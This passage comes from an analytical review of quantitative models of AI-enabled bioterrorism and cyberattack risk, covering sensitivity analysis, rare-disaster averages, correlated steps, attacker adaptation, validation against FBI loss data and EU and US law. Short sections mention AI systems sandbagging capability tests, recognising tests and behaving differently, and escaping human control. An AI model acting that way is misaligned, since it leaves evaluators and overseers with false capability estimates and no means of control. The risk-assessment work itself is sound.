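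*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a more general test, Borgonovo's delta index. Suppose somebody could learn the true value of one factor, such as the number of attackers. The distribution of possible totals would then shift or narrow, and the index measures the average size of that change:

δ = ½ × the average, over possible values x of the factor, of ∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy

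Here f(y) is the distribution of total harm, and f(y | x) is the distribution after learning that the factor equals x. An index of 0 means that learning the factor's value would not change the distribution of total harm.

In SaferAI's nine models, none of the four main factors explains the spread in total harm on its own, and SaferAI concludes that all four contribute about equally. If so, extensive research on one factor, such as the number of criminal groups, would leave most of the uncertainty in place. In the biological model, one factor is a clearer priority for research, but it is also the hardest to study.

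The indices are only as reliable as the ranges used to calculate them, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. A factor can therefore look unimportant just because the simulated experts were overconfident about it.

### Averages that depend on rare disasters

Expected deaths also depend on how many people an epidemic kills. The highest average in Righetti's main historical sources is 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, which gives about 62,000 expected deaths a year in the hand calculation with AI. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people can lower the average to 0.4 million, which gives about 5,500 expected deaths a year.

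An invented example shows how a few epidemics can dominate the average. Suppose that every epidemic kills at least 10,000 people, and that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls tenfold whenever the toll rises a hundredfold. The average death toll is 1 million if the worst possible epidemic kills 100 million people, and 3.2 million if it kills a billion. In the second case, only seven epidemics in a thousand kill more than 100 million people, but they account for over two-thirds of the average. A historian with records of 50 such epidemics would have a 70% chance of finding none that large, and would probably calculate an average that was much too low.

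A modeller can report the probability that deaths exceed a given number, rather than an average. The next table combines the invented epidemics with the 1.4% annual chance from the hand calculation.

| | Worst case kills 100 million | Worst case kills 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per epidemic | 1 million | 3.2 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 14,000 | 44,000 |
| Chance per year of more than 10,000 deaths | 1.4% | 1.4% |
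| Chance per year of more than 1 million deaths | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Chance per year of more than 100 million deaths | 0 | 0.009% |

Changing the worst case triples the expected deaths but barely affects the chance of exceeding 10,000 or a million. Someone planning hospital capacity for an epidemic of a million deaths could therefore use the fourth row without settling how bad the worst epidemic might be, but someone worried mainly about the last row needs to settle that first.

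History may also be a poor guide to the deadliest deliberate epidemics. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, forecasters (especially the experts) thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical data imply. Righetti suggests this may be because a virus that could kill so many people is much harder to design. But a deliberate epidemic is also less likely than a natural one to be very mild, because the attacker wants to kill people, so the average death toll could be higher or lower than the historical data imply.

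The cyber models have the same problem. When SaferAI used its human experts' estimates for ransomware against small firms, more than three-quarters of the simulated totals were below the average. The human experts' distributions also developed heavier tails as the AI became more capable, unlike the simulated experts' distributions. SaferAI asks experts for a range around an average and leaves them to account for rare catastrophes mentally. It acknowledges that this is difficult and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss.

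### Steps that succeed or fail together

A model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps can be badly wrong if the steps share a cause. Suppose an attacker's AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each step succeeds 90% of the time with a strong AI and 30% with a weak one. The average is 60%, so a modeller who treats two steps as independent will multiply 60% by 60% and get a 36% chance that both succeed. The correct figure is 45%, which comes from calculating the whole chain for each AI (81% for the strong one and 9% for the weak one) and then taking the average.

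| Number of steps | Chance of success if steps were independent | Correct chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 22% | 38% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |

The two columns differ because success at one step is evidence that the AI is strong. After one success, the chance that the AI is strong rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of passing the next step rises from 60% to 75%. With ten steps, a modeller who assumes the steps are independent underestimates the attacker's chance of success by a factor of 29.

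Righetti allowed for this dependence when raising the share of novices who get past the obstacles outside the laboratory from about 20%. If success in the laboratory is mostly luck, it is weak evidence of the person's ability, and simple multiplication is about right. A hand calculation using 20% gives an annual risk with AI of 0.9%. Righetti's three adjusted values, 26%, 33% and 50%, give 1.1%, 1.4% and 2.0%. Allowing for dependence can double the answer even in a model with few steps.

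Assuming independence has the opposite effect when a model estimates the chance of at least one attack. Halstead and Righetti combine the risks from five classes of attacker with a formula that treats the classes as independent. With the median superforecaster's figures, a hand calculation puts the baseline chance of a major worm at 26% a year. If the classes tended to attack in the same years, that chance would be lower. With complete overlap, it would fall to 12%, the risk from the most dangerous class alone. Some overlap is plausible, since both of the major worms of 2017 followed from the same leak.

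SaferAI fixes the benchmark score. In the example with strong and weak AI, that amounts to calculating the two chains separately, which gives 59% and 0.2% for five steps. Fixing the score accounts for whatever the benchmark measures about the AI, but not for other shared causes, such as a badly defended victim, unless the experts allow for them.

It also leaves open how well the benchmark predicts real attacks. If hacking puzzles are a poor guide, every estimate based on them is probably wrong in the same direction. Using a single expert for each draw captures part of this shared error, but an individual expert may also be unsure how good a guide the puzzles are. The program draws each factor separately from that expert's curves, so it will seldom simulate a case in which the puzzles are misleading about every factor at once.

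Treating the errors in different factors as independent makes the final range too narrow if the errors actually move together. Suppose a model multiplies four factors, each log-normal with a 90% range from a third of its median to three times its median. If the errors are independent, the product's 90% range runs from 1/9 of its median to 9 times its median. If the errors all move together, the range runs from 1/81 of the median to 81 times the median. The average also rises, from 2.4 to about 35 times the median.

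Modelling every such connection would take a lot of work. A model with n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might be correlated, so going from five factors to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. In SaferAI's ten-factor ransomware model, asking each expert one question about every pair at each of the five levels of AI ability would add 225 estimates to the 50 that each expert already made.

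According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But Jackson and colleagues also warn that the extra correlations may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose, which they see as a strong argument for using few factors. Halstead and Righetti agree, and cite research in which simple models forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse. They add that building a complex model involves more choices that outsiders can't easily check.

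The steps hidden in a short model still depend on each other, so an expert who gives one figure for an attacker's overall capability has to work out how those steps affect each other.

### The shape of the curve

Experts usually give a range, and the modeller chooses a curve to fit it. Righetti's 90% range for the share of novices who get past other obstacles is 10–70%. A log-normal curve fitted to that range has a median of 26%, which may be the source of one of the three published values. A beta curve fitted to it has a median of about 36%. Using 36% instead of 26% raises the hand-calculated risk with AI from 1.1% to 1.5%.

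The log-normal curve also gives about a 1% chance that more than 100% of people succeed. Righetti avoids this in the main model by fitting beta curves to shares, but uses log-normal curves by default in the reviewers' survey, partly because beta curves are less intuitive.

The choice of curve has a larger effect on averages. If a log-normal curve represents Righetti's range for deaths per epidemic, the average is 2.7 million deaths, and 40% of that comes from the one epidemic in 20 that kills more than 10 million. The range doesn't specify how deadly those epidemics are, so the choice of curve determines it. If the modeller cut the curve off at 10 million, the average would fall to 1.7 million. SaferAI's PERT curves always have such a cut-off.

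### Levels, ratios and rankings

In the biological model, willingness to attack has the largest effect on the annual risk. The treatment of extreme epidemics comes next, because it can change expected deaths about 11-fold, though it doesn't affect the chance of an epidemic. Including AI's knock-on effects changes the risk by a factor of 2.4, and the choice of curve matters less. Dependence between steps is harder to rank, because it changes GovAI's result by about a factor of two but could easily be the most important assumption in a model with ten steps. In the cyber models, the choice of experts is among the most important assumptions, since human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed more than tenfold.

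Estimates of the level of risk therefore deserve the least trust. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat their estimates as a guide to the order of magnitude. The biological model may not be accurate even to an order of magnitude, because changing one factor can move its estimate of the annual risk with AI from 0.6% to 9%.

The ratio of risk with AI to risk without it changes less, because anything that multiplies both risks equally cancels out. The chance that a release causes an epidemic has no effect on the ratio, and neither does the number of deaths, provided AI doesn't make the epidemics worse. Across the single-factor tests, the ratio ranges from about 3 to 18, a sixfold spread compared with 16-fold for the level of risk with AI. The ratio still varies because AI helps some attackers more than others. It is lower if people with doctorates are very willing to attack, because the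 baseline is already high and AI only doubles their laboratory success. Leaving out the knock-on effects also reduces the ratio, from 7.9 to 3.3.

The ranking of two measures can stay the same even when the level and the ratio are both far off. The previous section compared safeguards that keep AI from 80% of attackers with a defence that halves every attacker's chance of success. If B is the risk without AI and A is the risk with it, the safeguards leave a risk of 0.8B + 0.2A and the defence leaves 0.5A, so the safeguards are better whenever A is more than about 2.7 times B. The ratio of A to B is above 2.7 in all the single-factor tests, and also when the knock-on effects are left out. The safeguards therefore remain the better choice against a lone bioterrorist even if the level is wrong by a factor of ten.

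Changing two assumptions at once can still reverse the ranking. If the willingness of people with doctorates is at the top of its range and AI helps only the graduates, the ratio falls to 1.3 and the defence comes out well ahead.

The ranking is much less secure for ransomware against small firms. With the AI of late 2025, the ratio is 2.5, just low enough for the defence to leave less damage than the safeguards. With an AI that solves every benchmark task, the ratio is 5.7 and the order reverses, with annual damage of $295 million under the defence and $201 million under the safeguards.

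## What do the models leave out, and can they be checked?

The models in the earlier sections use the same kind of calculation for criminals and terrorists that engineers use to estimate how often a pump fails. A pump doesn't react to the estimate, but criminals and terrorists can study a target, notice its defences and change their plans. Risk analysts in the United States argued about this problem long before anyone applied the method to AI.

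### Attackers make choices

In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' possible decisions, such as which agent and target to choose, and computer simulations estimated the casualties. DHS then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) identifies mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support, and raises doubts about how DHS had represented terrorists.

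Five members of the review committee restated the last point in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They object that the experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as they would to an earthquake, even though terrorists look for the agent and target that best serve their purpose. The committee therefore wanted analysts to work out the attacker's best move from the attacker's goals, which would make the probability of each choice an output of the analysis rather than an input. One of its suggestions was a model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and responds, and the defender then reacts to the attack.

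Dividing a risk among many unlikely branches of the tree makes the total too low only if the analyst leaves branches out. If a thousand targets each have a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, the branches still add up to the whole risk. Parnell and colleagues argue that before September 2001 the method would have made the risk look insignificant, because it would have multiplied by small probabilities for al-Qaeda's choice of target and weapon. This argument fails because it is true only of a single branch.

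After seeing a draft, DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the committee's alternatives assume an attacker who knows which choices will do the most harm, which even the government's own simulations could not always predict. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe the consequences would be, and nobody had such data. DHS had also run a simpler decision analysis alongside the main one, and reported that it confirmed 75–80% of the priorities.

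Barry Ezell, who had polled experts for that reply, defended the method again in 2010 with several colleagues. They saw no fundamental difference between conditioning a probability on current knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, set out to disprove this with small examples. (Brown had been on the committee, so neither side was neutral.)

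In one example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan kills a million people if it succeeds. The defender can cut those deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each. The conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends protecting against B alone. But an attacker who can first find out whether B would work has a 40% chance of learning that it wouldn't, and would then try A.

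| | Attacker learns nothing new | Attacker learns whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attacker tries A | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that the attacker tries B | 100% | 60% |
| Chance of a successful attack | 60% | 72% |
| Expected deaths, protecting against B only | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Expected deaths, protecting against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender may not know. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting against both A and B. Protecting against B alone would look even worse if the attacker could see the defences and wanted to kill as many people as possible, because the attacker would switch to A and expected deaths would be 300,000.

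Ezell answered that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. That seems right, and it counts against relying on a single probability for an attacker's choice. But it doesn't show how often the error matters. In the same example, if the attacker's research could shift the two chances only slightly, the conventional recommendation would be correct.

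### Which AI models the objection reaches

The objection applies most directly to Righetti's model of bioterrorism, which includes a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable design. This is the kind of probability for a terrorist's decision that the committee criticised. Righetti keeps it at 50% in the main AI scenario, even though AI has become good at planning. If AI advice made a suitable choice certain, the hand calculation's annual risk with AI would double from 1.4% to 2.8%.

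The example of the two plans also shows a kind of uplift that a chain of steps can miss. Suppose an AI only tells the attacker whether plan B would work. The chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, but a modeller who fixed the plan in advance would find no uplift, because neither plan becomes any easier. SaferAI acknowledges that AI may help attackers with strategy and suggests looking for benchmarks that test this more directly.

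SaferAI's nine cyber models fix the type of attacker, the type of target and the attack route, so they can't represent attackers who switch to another kind of victim when the first is well defended. Real criminals adapt, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives the example of a ransomware gang that used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. The models also don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably attempt an attack that was more likely to work.

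Past success rates can mislead for a related reason. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both skilled and unskilled attackers succeeded about twice as often with attack B as with attack A (91% against 50% for skilled attackers, and 10% against 5% for unskilled ones). A still had the higher overall success rate, 46% against 11%, because skilled attackers nearly always used it. A defence that treated A as the weak point and pushed attackers to B would therefore roughly double their success rate. SaferAI partly guards against this by giving each scenario a single level of attacker, but skill can still vary a good deal within a level.

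Halstead and Righetti reason from attackers' interests in their worm model, but they then turn the conclusion into a probability, which is essentially the approach DHS defended. The objection matters most for one attacker who makes one attempt. It is weaker for ordinary crime, where thousands of criminals make many attempts each and their choices average out into fairly steady rates, at least until defences or profits change.

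### Causes outside the chain

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a different objection to chains of events. She argues that accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts interact in ways that nobody controls. The causes include commercial pressure, poor communication and weak oversight, which event trees usually leave out because they aren't events.

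In Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with the losses to prevent and maps how regulators control companies, managers control staff, and staff control machines. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early or too late, or if it ends too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the analyst works out why people might act that way. STPA produces no probabilities. Touzet and colleagues include it among the classical methods that AI risk modellers could adapt.

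The worm scenario shows what STPA could add. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry worm spread in 2017. In the GovAI model, slow patching affects the damage figure and perhaps the chance of an attack, but it is not a separate factor. An STPA analyst would start with the decision to install the fix and ask why so many organisations had not done so. Staff may not know which computers need the fix. Installing it interrupts work only at the manager's own organisation, while much of the benefit goes to others that the worm would have reached next. If AI helps people find flaws faster, software makers will publish more fixes and staff may fall further behind, leaving more machines exposed even though everybody is doing their job.

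Modellers respond that such causes can be added as nodes. Murray and colleagues describe adding a common parent, a variable with arrows to every step it affects. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, an AI developer is under strong pressure to release early 30% of the time. The pressure shortens both safeguard testing and the head start defenders get to fix their software.

| Pressure to release | Safeguards fail | Fixes come too late | Both |
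|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (30% of the time) | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Weak (70% of the time) | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| **Average** | **22%** | **32%** | **10.4%** |

Multiplying the two averages would give 7%, so a modeller who left out the pressure would underestimate the chance of both failures by about a third. Modelling the pressure as a node also shows a remedy that is missing from the chain. Removing the strong pressure would cut the chance of both failures from 10.4% to 2%.

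This answers only part of Leveson's objection. Someone still has to identify the cause and quantify it, and there is probably even less data on release pressure than on criminals. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent the loop in which attacks lead to more fixes, more fixes slow down patching, and slow patching allows more attacks. Jackson and colleagues mention simulations of many interacting agents as an alternative, but participants in their workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up with new risks.

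All the models depend on tests of what AI can do, so an organisational failure in testing could affect every model at once. A hurried evaluator may fail to get the best performance out of an AI system, or the system may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such an error, if included in a network, would influence the result more than any other parameter. Their cyber models assume that the tests are accurate.

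### Harms that have no scenario

SaferAI calls entirely new AI-enabled attacks unknown unknowns, which would need a different modelling approach. Murray and colleagues left such attacks out, partly because their model looks only twelve months ahead. Their example is an AI agent that attacks driverless vehicles with AI-driven worms. Since Guan and colleagues described a prototype worm in June 2026, twelve months looks like a long time to assume that new kinds of attack will stay rare, though the prototype doesn't show that Murray and colleagues were wrong.

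Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control and causes harm itself, is even harder to model. Murray and colleagues think their method would suit it, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But Jackson and colleagues point to the lack of historical analogues, and they know of no catalogue of steps like the one SaferAI used for cyberattacks. The intelligent-adversary objection also applies fully, because the AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

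Murray and colleagues exclude diffuse harms such as job losses or biased decisions. These harms hardly fit the equation, because usually nobody is attempting them and there is no moment of success.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods may effectively give a lower bound on the risk, because any list of scenarios is incomplete. A single model can cover very little. For example, SaferAI's small-firm model includes only about ten of the 200 ransomware groups of the right size. If three non-overlapping models estimate annual damage at $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, the total is at least $350 million, however many scenarios are missing.

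The modelled scenarios give a lower bound on total risk only if their estimates aren't too high. SaferAI assumes unrestricted access and unchanged defences, and both assumptions tend to raise its estimates. A modeller may also double-count criminals who switch between scenarios. For marginal risk, even perfect estimates would not guarantee a lower bound, because the missing scenarios could include some in which AI helps defenders and reduces harm.

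A developer who wants to release a model has to argue that its risk is low enough. A true lower bound on that risk can't establish this, although it can show that the risk is already too high.

### Checking a model without waiting for a catastrophe

Catastrophes caused by AI misuse are too rare for a model to be checked against records of them, as insurers can do with floods. The hand-calculated risk of an epidemic is 0.17% a year without AI and 1.4% with it. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 98% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher, so a quiet decade would hardly help to tell them apart. It would take about 210 years without an epidemic to rule out the higher rate with 95% confidence. An epidemic might settle the question sooner, but the model is meant to help prevent one.

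Comparing the present with a world without AI is also getting harder. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) suggests that most ransomware attacks may now involve AI, though a link could mean anything from a translated email to an AI running the whole attack. The other 16% would be a poor comparison group in any case, since criminals who avoid AI probably differ from the rest in other ways. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people for trials.

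Their September 2026 paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, assesses several substitutes. One is backtesting, in which the modeller runs the model on a past year and compares the output with what happened. SaferAI did something similar on a small scale when it compared the ransoms its model implied with an industry estimate. Backtesting suits common crimes best, but even for these, estimates of the damage vary widely, and incident records seldom show what part AI played. A model can also pass simply because the modeller took its inputs from the same data used to test it.

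Checking one part of a model at a time seems more promising. A trial can measure a single factor, such as how much AI helps novice hackers with a task, and researchers can compare the result with the model's estimate before they update the model. Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before such trials so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. The laboratory trial of novices found a much smaller effect than most forecasters had expected, which shows the value of registering predictions. But no trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, the factor that most affects Righetti's result. Even if each part of a model is accurate, the overall estimate can be wrong if the modeller has misjudged how the parts depend on each other.

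Murray and colleagues also think that firms which monitor cyberattacks could see some effects directly. One of their ransomware models predicts a substantial increase in attacks per group once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, the set of real software flaws. But in the small-firm model, the most likely number rises only from 200 to 250 a year, an increase that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

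Stability tests check whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change. For example, if different panels of experts rank the factors in the same order of importance, the ranking probably doesn't depend much on who took part. These tests can show that a model is fragile, but they can't show that it is accurate, because a model that gave the same answer whatever its inputs were would always pass.

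Jackson and colleagues most favor running several models side by side, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Agreement between models with different assumptions is a reason for more confidence, and comparing models that disagree can show which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters also weight each model by its past accuracy, which they can do because they see new results every day. For AI catastrophes, the weights would be another expert judgement.

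Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if the same people built them. Righetti wrote or co-wrote both GovAI models, the bioterrorism survey and the report on the laboratory trial. Researchers from SaferAI and Berkeley wrote the workshop paper together. Such overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes shared mistakes more likely.

### What cybercrime losses can show

Cybercrime is common enough to compare from year to year. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the AI-free baseline, but yearly loss figures compiled with a consistent method show no effect, this is significant evidence against the model.

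The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center publishes yearly figures for the United States. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026), reported losses were $20.877 billion in 2025, and complaints rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts the rise in losses at 26%, so the average loss per complaint rose about 7%. The FBI released these figures in April 2026, so a full total for 2026 is probably still some months away. The available data stop before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos.

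Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, far less than tenfold, but SaferAI's models don't predict a tenfold rise in that total. Each model covers a narrow type of attack and compares damage with AI to damage without it, not to the previous year's damage. In the hand calculation for ransomware against small firms, the AI of late 2025 raises damage to 2.5 times the baseline. If that happened gradually over three years, damage would grow by 36% a year. The 26% rise across all cybercrime neither supports such a forecast nor clearly contradicts it, because changes in cryptocurrency fraud, prices and reporting could have had effects of a similar size.

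The total is also the wrong figure for checking most of the models. Fraud accounted for almost 85% of the losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). Reported ransomware losses were only $32.3 million, from more than 3,600 complaints (Security Point Break, 2026). If ransomware losses had been ten times larger, the total would have been 1.4% higher.

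The ransomware figure alone doesn't help much. It averages about $9,000 per complaint, whereas SaferAI estimates that a successful attack on a small firm costs $815,000. Some complaints may concern attacks that failed or did little damage. But the FBI also warns that many victims leave out costs such as downtime and repairs, and recovery makes up four-fifths of SaferAI's estimate. The real damage could therefore change a lot without much effect on the reported figure.

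Many fraud victims never report their losses. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) puts total losses at roughly seven times the reported amount. If Americans had lost $150 billion in both 2024 and 2025, an increase in the reported share from 11% to 14% would explain the entire rise in reported losses.

The 2025 report also includes the FBI's first count of AI-related complaints. Security Boulevard reports that there were 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, or about 4% of total losses. That is about a fifth of the increase in total losses since 2024, though some of these scams presumably existed in 2024 too. The count probably misses many cases, because victims often can't tell that a criminal used AI. It also doesn't show how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift. There is no count for earlier years,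 so nobody can calculate a trend yet.

A fairer test would use a crime whose victims know what they lost. Invoice fraud is a good candidate because the victim knows the size of the payment and because it has the largest rise in SaferAI's models. The modellers would have to state in advance how much they expected reported losses to grow and what they assumed about defences and attackers' access to AI. Otherwise they could explain a failed prediction by saying that defences had improved. Murray and colleagues advise keeping a record of the best freely downloadable models and the best restricted ones, since attackers may use either. They admit that AI and crime are changing together so quickly that it is hard to attribute a trend to any one level of capability.

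The prediction would also have to be narrow enough that the actual outcome could prove it wrong. Given the AI of late 2025, SaferAI's 90% range for average annual damage from ransomware against small firms is so wide that it includes everything from a tenth of the baseline to sixteen times the baseline.

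## Do such models lead to better decisions?

How precise a model needs to be depends on how it will be used. Even a range as wide as SaferAI's for ransomware is enough to make a decision if every value in it would lead to the same choice. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another.

### Four uses

Ranking safeguards is probably the least demanding use of these models. In the earlier comparison of safeguards on AI with a defence against all attackers, the modeller only had to know whether AI multiplies the risk by more than about 2.7.

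Deciding whether to release an AI model requires an estimate of the total risk across all important scenarios, which no single risk model here provides. If the decision-maker has a limit on risk, the top of the estimated range should fall below it, which is why Jackson and colleagues recommend conservative assumptions and upper bounds for this use. If the decision-maker weighs the risk against the benefits of release, the relevant figure is the average, which depends heavily on rare disasters.

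Setting a threshold is harder still, because the modeller has to run the calculation backwards. Suppose a government wants the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker to stay below 0.5%, and a developer asks what trial result would breach that limit. In the hand calculation from Righetti's figures, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by about eight percentage points, if nothing else changed. The required increase is 91 points at the bottom of Righetti's range for graduates' willingness to attack, while at the top the risk exceeds the limit even without AI. Koessler and colleagues' proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds depends on this calculation, which in this case is compatible with almost any capability threshold.

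Righetti's own comparison with a company's threshold has a similar problem. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti compares this with the estimate that AI would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. Both figures describe the same harm, but only the number of deaths meets OpenAI's definition. Averages seem more appropriate than medians for an expected value, and using them raises the increase to about 50,000 deaths or $440 billion, both of which meet the definition.

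The definition also specifies how large a harm must be, but not how likely. Every epidemic in Righetti's model kills at least 10,000 people, so all of them are severe under the definition. A developer still needs to know how likely such an epidemic must be before the company has to act.

The fourth use is choosing what to measure next. The modeller needs to know which uncertainties could change a decision, and these aren't always the largest.

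### When is more research worth paying for?

Decision analysts put a price on research by asking how much it would improve the choice that follows. The value of perfect information is

expected benefit of choosing after learning the truth − expected benefit of the best choice now

If no possible result would change the choice, the value is zero, however uncertain the estimate.

In an invented example, a developer thinks its AI model is equally likely to add $50 million, $500 million or $5 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks. A safeguard would prevent 80% of the added damage. It would cost $10 million a year, or $200 million if it also blocked many legitimate users.

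| Added damage | Damage prevented | Net gain if the safeguard costs $10 million | Net gain if it costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $40 million | $30 million | −$160 million |
| $500 million | $400 million | $390 million | $200 million |
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $3.99 billion | $3.8 billion |
| **Average** | **$1.48 billion** | **$1.47 billion** | **$1.28 billion** |

The developer's estimate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, but this doesn't change the decision about the cheap safeguard, which is worth having in every row.

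The expensive safeguard is also the better choice on average, but it wastes $160 million a year if the true figure is $50 million. A study that revealed the true figure would let the developer avoid that loss. Since there is a one in three chance that the figure is $50 million, the study is worth up to $53 million a year.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose a study gives a reassuring result 80% of the time when the true figure is $50 million, and 10% of the time when it is higher. After a reassuring result, there is still a 10% chance that the true figure is $5 billion. The safeguard would then prevent $472 million in harm on average, more than twice its cost, so the developer should buy it whatever the study finds. The study looks fairly good but is worth nothing for this decision. It could change the decision only if a reassuring result left less than about a 4% chance for each of the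 two higher figures.

This is relevant to the laboratory trial of novices. Its results lowered the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2% a year. That is useful for deciding about safeguards only if somebody would keep a safeguard at 0.3% and drop it at 0.2%. (The trial may still be worth its cost for other reasons, such as improving later forecasts.)

Research can also be worth little when two options are close. For ransomware against small firms by attackers using the AI of late 2025, the defence leaves $129 million of damage a year and the safeguards leave $135 million. Better data could easily reverse the order, but choosing wrongly costs only $6 million. If attackers had an AI that solves every benchmark task, choosing the defence by mistake would cost $94 million, so research on whether they have one is worth more.

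### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a voluntary way to comply, which the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed as adequate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter say they assumed that about 5–15 companies would fall under these rules.

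Measure 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", starting from scenarios, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm. But the estimate may be qualitative, and one of the Code's examples combines an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. So a signatory may be able to satisfy both measures without calculating anything. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts haven't agreed on what it is. If regulators came to see quantified causal models as the state of the art, companies might have to build them, though they could argue that the Code permits qualitative estimates.

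The Code also lets companies base the final decision mainly on capabilities. Under Measure 4.1, companies judge most systemic risks by sorting AI models into tiers. They must define these tiers by capability and may supplement them with risk estimates. Measure 4.2 allows companies to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

A causal model would probably be most useful for Measure 7.3, which requires companies to give the EU's AI Office their risk modelling results and to compare the risk an AI model poses with safeguards in place to the risk it poses at its full ability. This comparison is very close to the earlier calculation with an access factor, which SaferAI's current models leave out.

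American state laws define the harm more exactly but specify less about method. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The law gives no probability at which a risk becomes material. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, but not to quantify that risk.

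The definition fits some existing risk models better than others. It includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so Righetti's scenario qualifies. A cyberattack counts only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, which would exclude many crimes of the kind SaferAI modelled. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes more of them. For example, in the hand calculation for small firms, the AI of late 2025 is associated with $258 million of damage a year, spread over nearly 300 attacks that cost less than $1 million each.

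New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced AI models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years.

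### Who uses the models?

There is little public evidence that anyone has used a causal model to make a decision, and legal demand for such models doesn't show that anyone has. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues described risk modelling for AI as underused and found that published attempts to estimate risk mostly stopped at measuring capabilities. Jackson and colleagues were still discussing the obstacles to adoption in September 2026.

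The wording of some company policies seems to call for a risk model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* compares these companies' cyber thresholds. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets one at enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Risk models calculate expected harm, but the threshold includes no figure to compare it with. Meta starts from outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, and works back to the threat scenarios that could produce them. Anthropic's Risk Reports may come closer, but none of these examples is a documented release decision that depended on a calculated probability of harm.

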